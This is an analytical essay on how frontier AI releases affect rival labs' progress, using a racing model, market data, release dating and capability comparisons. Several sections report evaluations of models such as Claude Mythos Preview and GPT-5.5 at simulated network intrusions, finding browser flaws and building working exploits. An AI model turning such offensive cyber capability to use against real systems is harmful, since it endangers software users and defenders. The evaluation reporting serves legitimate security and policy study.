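*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* works out the case for openness mathematically. In its model, each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Labs that arrive earlier have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. With three labs that each spend half their computing power on research, the dangerous period of development lasts 18 months. It would last 69 months if a rule held all three to the same share,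 set to maximise their joint gain.

The reason for the difference is how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For a racing lab, the threshold is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

There are N = 3 labs, and their monthly discount rate, r = 0.25 percent, measures how much they dislike waiting. κ = 0.075 measures how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds, and π = 0.5 is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With these values, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent of hazard a month, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. Most of the gap comes from the prize, and the rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates.

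If every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so each lab has to take the whole danger into account. The threshold falls to 0.25 percent, and the labs slow to the coordinated pace.

Real releases differ from this in ways that matter. The paper names three:

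- Labs publish after a delay, which gives them a head start.
- They keep some research private.
- Foreign rivals can use what they publish.

If only one lab publishes everything, the others can use its findings and still compete for the prize.

In the calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, while a three-month head start multiplies them by only 1.25. Copying that takes a few months could therefore still make leading much less attractive, even if it doesn't stop the race.

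The result also depends on the assumption that labs learn about safety as time passes. Without it, labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The 50 percent figure for research is also assumed, and κ is set so that racing labs choose it. The model therefore can't show how strongly real labs compete.

Two simplifications in the model rule out two of the main ways Google or OpenAI could react to a competitor's release. Labs can't change their research shares along the way, so a code red can't happen. Their computing power also grows at a fixed rate, so a lab can't respond by buying more chips.

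The model does support Habryka's worry about the number of companies in the race. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into research, and the dangerous period lasts 27.7 months. It lasts 18 months with three labs and 14.6 with four. A release that persuades a fourth company to join could shorten the dangerous period by more than three months, far more than a typical code red would. But this assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, the incentive to race doesn't necessarily grow beyond three labs, although the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

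So far, there is little sign that copying has discouraged the leading labs. Google and OpenAI increased their efforts after losing ground, and spending on AI chips kept rising after R1. Spending might have risen even faster if leads had lasted longer, so copying may still have discouraged some investment. But the recorded cases give a lab little reason to expect that its release will make rivals ease off.

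### What share prices reveal

Investors also respond to releases, sometimes sharply. Taboga compared the market's reactions to DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, two Chinese models that came close to the frontier. The figures are changes in closing price from the first to the last day of each period.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
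| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| NVIDIA | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but different companies suffered most. DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1 very cheaply, so investors feared that labs would need fewer chips than expected. Kimi K3, which wasn't especially cheap, mainly gave customers another strong model to choose from. That was bad news for MiniMax and Zhipu AI because they sell similar models and have few other businesses.

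Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The results also depend on the dates chosen, because the market barely reacted to R1 until four days after its release.

Even a clean measurement of the market's reaction wouldn't show how much a release sped up research. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, and research can speed up while expected profits fall. NVIDIA's shares dropped because investors expected labs to buy fewer chips, but between April 2025 and April 2026 its quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion. The drop would have been a misleading guide to whether AI development was speeding up or slowing down.

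The 35 percent fall in Zhipu AI's share price also doesn't show whether the release slowed the company's research or sped it up. A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money for chips, which could slow its research. But the loss of customers could also push its managers to work faster on the next model.

Share prices are even weaker evidence about the labs at the frontier. Google's AI research is only one part of Alphabet, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in either period. For those two, Taboga had to use futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. The futures fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent after Kimi K3 was released, but there may be few people trading them, so their prices are a poor guide even to what investors think. A lab's chip orders and staff assignments before and after a release would be much better evidence, but labs rarely publish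 them.

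## Estimating the effect from dates and trends

The time a rival takes to match a new model can be much longer or much shorter than the time the release saved the rival, as the history of GPT-3 shows.

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Seven months later, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, according to *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, 23 months after the paper. When a reader asked how much GPT-3 had sped up such projects, Cottier replied that this was much more difficult to estimate.

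Even the lag depends on which events one picks. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it for a year, and Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's publication | End of Gopher's training | 7 months |
| End of GPT-3's training | End of Gopher's training | About 14 months |
| GPT-3's publication | Gopher's publication | About 18 months |

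Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3 came out. Cottier estimates that Meta took 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model and another four months to publish it, which means Meta didn't start for about 16 months. Despite this long lag, GPT-3 may have sped Meta up considerably, since Meta set out to copy it and might otherwise not have built such a model for years.

A very short lag between two releases usually suggests that the first did little to speed up the second. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the two models about equally good at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing one simulated attack in 6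 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos in 16 days. Even if it had heard about the model on 24 February, when Anthropic began using an early version internally, it would have had only 58 days, less than the three months Epoch AI allows for a training run. Anthropic's announcement can't have changed much at OpenAI, except perhaps the launch date.

Lags have generally shrunk. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, while the median leader since February 2024 has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. But labs now release models more often and in smaller steps, so a leader would lose its place sooner even if no lab learned anything from another. The shorter lags therefore don't show that releases speed rivals up more than they used to.

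### How early GPT-3 came

In 2022, Cottier made the most careful published attempt to estimate an acceleration from dates. Cottier first used three methods to estimate when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, given only what they knew just before it appeared.

The first method extends past trends in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. Cottier drew five trend lines through earlier models, some for language models only and some for all AI systems. The lines reached GPT-3's total 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after its publication. Cottier trusted the language trends most and gave them 60 percent of the weight, for a weighted average of 25 months.

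These trend lines describe the typical notable model, but GPT-3 was among the models trained with the most compute. The second method corrects for this. Labs fairly often trained models with ten times the compute of the trend line, so Cottier calculated when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The answer was late July 2020, only two months after the GPT-3 paper.

For the third, Cottier relied on a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and thought GPT-3 had "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

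| Method | Expected arrival after the actual date | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute trend | 25 months | 30% | 7.5 months |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 months | 50% | 1.0 month |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% | 2.4 months |
| Weighted average | | | About 11 months |

Cottier put a margin of 10 months on either side of each estimate. If the three errors are independent, the combined margin is √(3² + 5² + 2²), or about 6 months, which gives the published 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months.

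That interval is too narrow. The 10-month margin is one standard deviation of the trend estimates, excluding the 75-month one. If errors are normally distributed, one standard deviation either side covers about 68 percent of cases, not 90. Correcting this alone widens the interval to roughly 1 to 21 months. The first two methods also use the same data, so their errors aren't independent, and Cottier says the interval should be wider for that reason.

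The average is also sensitive to judgement. Swapping the weights of the first two methods raises it from 11 months to 15.5. The 75-month line, which Cottier excluded from the margin but kept in the average, raises the first method's estimate from 19 months to 25. The choice between the two compute methods matters most, since GPT-3 was two years early by one and barely early by the other.

### What GPT-3 did for DeepMind and Google

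A model can arrive 11 months early without speeding anyone else up by 11 months. Mythos Preview is a recent example. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's own capability scores, estimates that the model was six to nine months of normal progress ahead of one Anthropic had released two months earlier. By Cottier's first method, it was therefore four to seven months early, yet OpenAI had something comparable within weeks, at least for cyberattacks. A release ahead of the trend would surprise people who knew only the trend, but a well-informed rival knows more than that.

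Cottier separately judged that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling of language models at two rivals, DeepMind and Google, by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier started from the 11-month figure and lowered it because interest in large language models had been growing at the top labs since 2018, which the compute trend didn't fully capture, and because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Cottier widened the interval because he had "almost no knowledge" of either lab's plans.

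The most relevant testimony about a rival with similar ideas is Geoffrey Irving's account that DeepMind was already scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. DeepMind wanted them for alignment research, so it had its own reason to build such a model. Rethink Priorities concludes that DeepMind and Google already had the necessary engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the conviction that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable.

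The organisational push that Irving credited to GPT-3 could have been anything from a few encouraging emails to a doubled allocation of chips. DeepMind started Gopher's main training run in November 2020, more than five months after the GPT-3 paper, so the paper had time to change the plan. If the six-month estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished in about June 2021 without GPT-3. Since the work was already under way, the saving seems to me more likely to fall in the lower half of Cottier's range than the upper half, and the chance that DeepMind gained almost nothing is probably higher than the few percent the interval implies.

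Google is harder to judge. In January 2020 it published Meena, a chatbot trained with more than a third of GPT-3's compute. At the rate training compute for language models was then growing, Google would have passed GPT-3's total between June and August 2020. It published no comparable model that year, even after GPT-3 came out. Turc told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI, but that it was unclear whether they would have made it a priority. Compute trends can suggest when a lab would have had the resources to build a model independently, but the actual date also depends on its managers' priorities.

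Several other weaknesses affect both labs:

- **One remark counts twice.** The researcher who said "about a year earlier" supplies a fifth of the 11-month estimate and is also part of Cottier's evidence for the six-month one. People are not very good at such questions. When METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI tools had changed the value of their work, its own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.
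- **Silence is weak evidence.** Cottier doubts that another lab was about to build its own GPT-3, partly because nobody announced a similar model for a year. But DeepMind had one for the last five months of that year and didn't announce it.
- **The comparison case shifts.** OpenAI had published its scaling laws, which predicted that larger models would keep improving, four months before GPT-3. Holding back GPT-3 alone would have left rivals with that paper. Cottier also estimates that without both papers another lab would have taken six months to make the discovery, but this is the same estimate used again and doesn't confirm the first.

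Better dates might separate the effect of publication from that of leaks, which Cottier couldn't do. Rivals may have heard of GPT-3 in the seven months or so before the paper came out. The paper was deliberately dull, and public interest took off only about seven weeks later, in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations of it writing software. A record of when DeepMind assigned more chips to Gopher could show whether leaks, the paper or the demonstrations mattered. Publication can't have caused a change made in March, but the demonstrations might have caused one made in August.

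### Progress before and after a release

With many releases to study, researchers might be able to use statistics instead of this kind of judgement. The simplest method is a before-and-after comparison, which measures how fast models improved before a release, projects that pace forward, and attributes any improvement beyond it to the release.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, looks like a good candidate for this kind of estimate. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. Extending the slower trend shows when rivals would have reached the scores of their first reasoning models if the old pace had continued.

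| Rival's model | Released | Score | Old trend reaches that score | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | October 2025 | 9 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21 January 2025 | 136.2 | April 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | February 2026 | 12 months |

The gains in the table combine the value of the idea of reasoning models with the value of learning it from OpenAI. They are measured against the old trend, which describes a world in which nobody, including DeepSeek and Anthropic, ever built a reasoning model. To isolate the effect of o1's release, the right comparison is with a world in which OpenAI built o1 but kept it secret while the other labs continued their own work.

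Chance also makes the effect hard to estimate. Epoch AI calculates a range in which the next leading model without reasoning would score 90 percent of the time. For the week of R1's release, that range was 129.6 to 139.7. R1 scored at about the upper end, so an unusually good model without reasoning might have done about as well.

The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best fit put the change of pace on 8 April 2024, with a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The whole interval falls before the release of o1-preview, which seems to rule out that release as the cause.

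Epoch AI's method would find a bend around April even if reasoning models were responsible for the whole change. The analysis fitted two straight lines and required them to meet. Reasoning models seem to have brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, and a fit that allows no jump has to start the steeper line early to reach the later scores. In the September 2026 update, the two lines are 4.7 points apart on the day of o1-preview's release. Extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024.

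The same choice can change the size of an effect. When Anthropic looked for a bend in its own models' scores, it estimated a 1.86-times speed-up when it started the new trend at Claude Opus 4.5 and a 4.28-times speed-up when it started one model later. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

Epoch AI notes that in the months around o1's release, labs were also spending more computation on each answer and relying more on reinforcement learning. The acceleration showed up mainly in mathematics and programming. It didn't appear in WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, although there were few early results to compare.

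New chips can cause the same confusion. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. NVIDIA had released a chip up to six times as efficient in the meantime, so the lower cost may be due to better hardware rather than OpenAI's paper.

### Labs that a release affects more and less

A second method, which economists call difference-in-differences, tries to remove such shared causes by comparing two groups of labs. One group is heavily exposed to the release, for instance because it lacked the idea, and the other is less exposed. The estimated effect is the change in the exposed group minus the change in the other group.

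Suppose that after a release, the exposed labs reach the next level three months ahead of their old schedule, and the less exposed labs reach it two months ahead. The method attributes the one-month difference to the release. This is correct if a new chip sped up all the labs by two months. But if the release itself sped up the less exposed labs by two months, its effect on the exposed labs was three months, and the estimate is two months too low.

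Exposure to a rival's release is hard to rule out among frontier labs, because a lab that never touches a competitor's model can still learn from the competitor's announcements and former staff. An unexposed lab would need to have no contact with people from the industry, and such a lab is unlikely to be at the frontier.

Labs also consider each other's launches when choosing their own dates. In February 2026, OpenAI timed its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex to coincide with Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.6, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*. A statistical comparison would record OpenAI improving on the day of Anthropic's release, even though OpenAI had already finished its model and chose that day to announce it.

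The method also needs data on internal models, which outsiders rarely have. For its first report on frontier risks, METR needed access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about their use (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Even for public models, AISI observed that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates of frontier capabilities without any new release.

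Comparing two skills within one lab avoids some of these problems, because work on both uses the same chips and much of the same staff. If a release reveals a better way to train models for coding but nothing about biology, researchers can check whether a rival's models improved more at coding than at biology. But if the rival reacted by moving people from biology to coding, its progress in biology will have slowed, and the comparison will exaggerate the gain from the release.

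### Disclosure in programming contests

The clearest measured effect of disclosure comes from outside AI development. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies how records are broken in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. In its mathematical model, a competitor either starts afresh or improves one part of the best known solution. If competitors can see the best solution, more of them can improve it, so records should be broken faster.

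The test used 19 programming contests with about 46,000 entries. The problems had no known efficient exact method, so contestants kept looking for better approximations. In the earlier contests, everyone could see everyone else's code from the start. The organisers later kept entries hidden for the first two days.

Yin and Wang compared the hidden phases with the open phases of the same contests and with the same period in the fully open contests. Over equal periods, the open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the hidden ones.

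This is better evidence than any comparison of AI labs, because the organisers rather than the contestants set the rule. It still isn't a proper experiment, because the open contests were held earlier, perhaps with different contestants, and within a contest the open phase always came later, when people knew the problem better.

The figure of 2.3 doesn't transfer to AI labs. It counts records, however small, so it doesn't mean that solutions improved 2.3 times as fast. A contestant could copy the leader's entire program and test a change at once, but a lab using a competitor's model through an API sees no code and may need months and many chips to test its own version. The contestants who gained most were presumably those without a solution as good as the leader's, whereas an informed rival may already have one. The contests most closely resemble small developers modifying open-weight models.

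Yin and Wang suggest that their results apply to frontier AI, and one of them may apply better than the headline figure. In data-science contests with hidden solutions, the record holder kept breaking the record at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of breaking it fell steadily. A lab that withholds its best model has a similar advantage, because only its own researchers can build on it.

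Their data also give a reason to distrust before-and-after comparisons. In all nine fields, which include AI benchmarks, records came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. If three labs set records in the two months after a release, the release may have caused them, or they may be a burst that would have happened anyway. The number of records also varies far more from case to case than it would if records occurred independently, so a trend line predicts what would have happened without the release less reliably than its fit to past data suggests.

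### Making an estimate

No statistical method works well here, so a lab or an outside analyst has to estimate the effect separately for each rival. The following procedure at least makes the guesses explicit.

1. **List the rivals.** Include every lab with the staff and chips to build the capability soon, and treat each one separately. GPT-3 probably did very different things for DeepMind and for Meta.
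2. **Date what each rival had.** Write down how far along it was on the day of the release, from a bare idea to a trained model, and what the evidence is.
3. **Estimate two arrival dates.** One is with the release and the other without it. For the second, state which earlier papers and which later releases by other labs remain in place, since the next revealing release limits how much time this one can save.
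4. **Give ranges.** Use a low, a middle and a high value, and check how far the answer moves when the weights change.
5. **Record the estimate and return to it.** The date with the release will become known, and a lab can check whether it judged the rival's absorption time correctly. The other date never will, but later disclosures can narrow it.

The range matters because the possible gains are usually lopsided. Cottier's estimate for DeepMind and Google has a middle value of six months and a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. A common approximation of the average weights each end of such an interval by 0.185 and the middle value by 0.63, which gives 7.3 months. Using only the middle value would therefore understate the expected effect by more than a month.

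DeepMind's Gopher model shows how much a disclosure can change an estimate. In the summer of 2021, an outsider would have found no sign that DeepMind had matched GPT-3 and might have thought it was more than a year behind. That December, DeepMind's paper revealed that a year earlier it had finished training Gopher, which was stronger than GPT-3. An analyst who had taken DeepMind's silence as proof that it depended on OpenAI's lead would have had to move both dates in the estimate earlier.

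## Finding the capabilities that only the new release has

A lab launching a model usually compares it with the lab's previous one. That comparison measures the lab's progress, but a rival gains only from capabilities it couldn't already get elsewhere. If three available models already write good training code, a fourth that does it equally well adds almost nothing to the rival's research.

A unique capability is something the new model can do that no model already available to the user can do at similar cost and effort. People have access to different models, so the same capability may be unique for a student but not for an engineer at Google.

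### How the answer changes with the baseline

Suppose a lab tests its new model on 100 tasks and the model solves 70. The best public rival solves 60, so the new model leads by 10 tasks. But other existing models solve some tasks that the best rival can't, which brings the total for all existing models to 66. Adding the new model raises that total to 74, so 74 − 66 = 8 tasks are solved only by the new model. The new model also fails at 74 − 70 = 4 tasks that at least one older model can solve.

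The next table adds invented figures for other baselines. In each row, the unique share is 70 minus the number of tasks that both sides solve.

| Baseline | Whom it suits | Baseline solves | Both solve | Unique to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's previous model | Customers who use only this lab | 55 | 53 | 17 |
| The best public rival | Customers choosing between two products | 60 | 58 | 12 |
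| The best open-weight model | People whom the closed labs ban or don't serve | 48 | 47 | 23 |
| All existing models together | Anyone who can pay for any of them | 66 | 62 | 8 |
| A rival's internal model | That rival's own staff | 72 | 69 | 1 |

The new model solves 12 tasks that the best single rival can't. Its total is only 10 tasks higher because the rival solves two that the new model can't. To find such differences, a lab has to keep the result for each task as well as the total.

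A rival lab's baseline should be its internal model plus everything it can buy. In the example, the release lets the rival's staff do at most one new task, and perhaps none if another public model can already do that task. The releasing lab can't see the rival's internal model, so it has to guess at the most important row in the table.

Labs sometimes choose other baselines when they assess marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list human performance and the state of the world at an earlier date among the options. A fixed date is a poor baseline for estimating acceleration, because comparing a 2026 release with the models of 2023 would credit it with three years of progress by the whole industry. Williams and colleagues also warn that a lab that relies on what a competitor has published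 may overestimate the competitor's model, since companies use different tests and may exaggerate. The lab would then underestimate what its own release adds.

In security, the relevant baseline may be an opponent's model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study attackers and defenders who draw on the same AI models. In this game, defenders benefit from having a better AI model than the attackers, but giving both sides the same upgrade can leave defenders worse off. An attacker only needs a working attack, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it.

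### Models used together

The figure of 66 counts the tasks that at least one existing model can do alone. People can also divide a task between models. If one model can find the right part of a large program and another can repair it, together they may finish a job that neither could finish alone. Williams and colleagues cite Jones and colleagues (2024) to argue that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination than either is alone.

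Combining models can raise or lower the unique share. Suppose teams of existing models solve 69 of the 100 tasks instead of 66. If adding the new model still brings the total to only 74, its contribution falls from 8 tasks to 5. But if teams that include the new model bring the total to 80, the release adds 11. A lab that tests only single models could miss both effects.

### Making the comparison fair

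A capability can look unique to one model because that model was tested under more favorable conditions. The simplest safeguard is to give every model the same tasks, tools, budget and number of attempts, though matching each one takes some care.

Token budgets matter a great deal when comparing recent models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers six security tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved only five of them every time. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time as well. The apparent gap in ability came from how many tokens each model needed. Extra tokens still cost money, which is why the definition of a unique capability refers to similar cost.

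Chance can also make a capability look unique. If an older model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts about 5 percent of the time. The opposite error occurs when testers pool many old models. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 23 percent of the time. If ten such models get five attempts each, at least one will succeed 92 percent of the time. The new model should therefore get as many attempts as the whole group combined, or the group will look stronger than it is.

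Developers know how to get the best out of their own models. If they spend weeks adjusting prompts for the new model but run rival models on default settings, part of the measured gap between them will reflect that extra effort. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models in July 2026 because it had made no special effort to improve their performance.

The tasks also need to be absent from the models' training data. Otherwise a model may repeat a published answer, and newer models are more likely to have been trained on it. In April 2026, Anthropic published examples of software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The training data of a model trained that summer may include those examples, so if the model identifies one of the flaws, that is very little evidence that it can find such flaws without having seen the answer.

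### What AISI and Mozilla found with Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test case because Anthropic first released it only to selected partners, so they could start securing important software before similar models spread. Several organisations have since tested whether it could do things that other models couldn't.

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. A model with a fairly high success rate could still fail ten times, so three successes against none is weaker evidence than it sounds. Average progress is more informative. Mythos Preview completed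 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16.

The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

GPT-5.5 soon completed the same attack, at first in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). For people without access to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was the first model that could do this. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, so Anthropic still had some lead on these tests.

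Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser, which it fixed in Firefox 150, released in April 2026. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes. The search with Mythos Preview led to about 12 times as many.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes that increase to both better models and much better techniques for using them. After the first fixes in February, Mozilla built software that had the model search one file after another and prove each flaw with a working test. The software also discarded duplicates. Mozilla developed this system with Opus 4.6, which was already finding many unknown flaws, and later switched to Mythos Preview.

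Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111 beyond the 271. It splits those 111 roughly into thirds: flaws that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other versions of Firefox, flaws that other models found in the same system, and flaws found by other methods. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 flaws, and other models found about 37. These totals aren't a fair comparison, because Mozilla doesn't say how much of the code each model searched.

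Mozilla could still run a better test by using Opus 4.6 in the finished system, with the same budget, on the version of Firefox from before the fixes and counting how many of the 271 flaws it finds. Opus 4.6 came out before Mozilla published the fixes, so it can't have seen them in training.

Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, though it bases a high rating on the type of crash and doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit it. It also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*. Mythos Preview therefore showed no new kind of ability compared with the best researchers, but it found more flaws in less time. That is a large advantage when there are few elite researchers and a browser has millions of lines of code.

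A search of cURL, an open-source program that transfers data between computers, had the opposite result. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said that other AI tools had earlier found a dozen or more, and called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester, points out that cURL is small and unusually well checked. The other tools had also searched it first, as Stenberg conceded, and may have already found the easy flaws. The number of new flaws a model finds depends partly on how many earlier searches missed, so it can't be used to rank models unless they all start from the same code.

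### What the replications gave the models in advance

Security companies soon tried to find the same flaws with older or smaller models. They concentrated on two of Anthropic's examples, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in another, OpenBSD. The FreeBSD flaw is a common type of error, while the OpenBSD flaw is much subtler and had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

Fort gave small, cheap models the faulty piece of code in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works at AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test with a plain prompt, and Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a more structured one. AISLE then went further in *System Over Model*, where its software had to search for the flaws itself.

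| Test | Models | What they got in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Eight small or cheap models | The faulty function, some background and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the type of error | All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw |
| Semgrep | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, eight runs each | The right file and a request to find the flaw | None found either flaw from the whole file |
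| Vidoc Security | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | A standard procedure for reviewing code in sections | Vidoc concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic described |
| AISLE | Small models, some with 3.6 billion active parameters | Software that works through the whole codebase | Repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw |

The results differ mainly because the testers did different amounts of the work for the models. An operating system has a huge number of functions, and choosing the right one is a large part of finding a flaw. Fort's test skipped that step, as Fort acknowledges. According to the review, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the program and a prompt that amounted to asking it to find a vulnerability. Semgrep's test is closer to that, but it was still easier because Semgrep named the file.

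AISLE's second test partly answers this objection. If ordinary software can divide a program into pieces and a cheap model can check each one, then the ability to find the FreeBSD flaw wasn't unique to Mythos Preview. According to the review, AISLE doesn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way. No published test shows an older model finding that flaw without considerable help, unless Vidoc's structured procedure counts as little help.

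False alarms further weaken the case for the small models. Fort gave six of them the faulty and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only one made no mistakes. If a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them faulty, and a model wrongly flags 20 percent of the good ones, a person would have to sort through about 2,000 false reports to find the ten real flaws. Any judgment that a small model can find a flaw at similar cost and effort has to count that work.

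Cloudflare, one of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview, saw the same problem in other models, whose reports contained far more doubtful flaws than solid ones. It found Mythos Preview clearly better, especially at combining several small flaws into one working demonstration.

AISLE and Semgrep sell products that compete with Anthropic's offering, and Anthropic also had reason to present its model as exceptional. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* observes that AISLE and Vidoc used their replications to challenge the claim of exclusivity without disputing how well Mythos Preview performed. A model can be the best available even if other models can reproduce most of its advertised examples.

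### Where Mythos Preview stood apart

The clearest gap is in turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave its models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Semgrep and AISLE didn't test this ability. Fort asked models to describe how they would build an attack but didn't have them build one.

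GPT-5.5 closed the gap with Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network, but not on ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. The review reports that Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two. If we take the higher figure for each model, Mythos Preview reached that level on at least 16 flaws where GPT-5.5 didn't.

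On other tasks, Mythos Preview may have been worse than its predecessors. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* tested 17 configurations on one type of flaw, which lets users of a program see other people's records. Mythos came 15th by the share of flaws it found. The ranking is unreliable because Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the rest and ran it in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once. Still, "cybersecurity" is too broad a category. Mythos Preview had a unique ability to build attacks on browsers, a short-lived lead in attacking simulated networks, and perhaps no lead in finding certain common errors.

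### How long a capability stays unique

A lab can measure how long a capability stays unique by counting the time until another model can do the same thing for the same user. For someone who could use both companies' models, Mythos Preview's ability to complete AISI's first simulated attack was unique for 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. For OpenAI's staff, the time was probably zero or less, since they must have had GPT-5.5 before its release.

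People who rely on open-weight models wait longer. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the day a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

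Other estimates range from three months to ten.

| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | About 3 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 |
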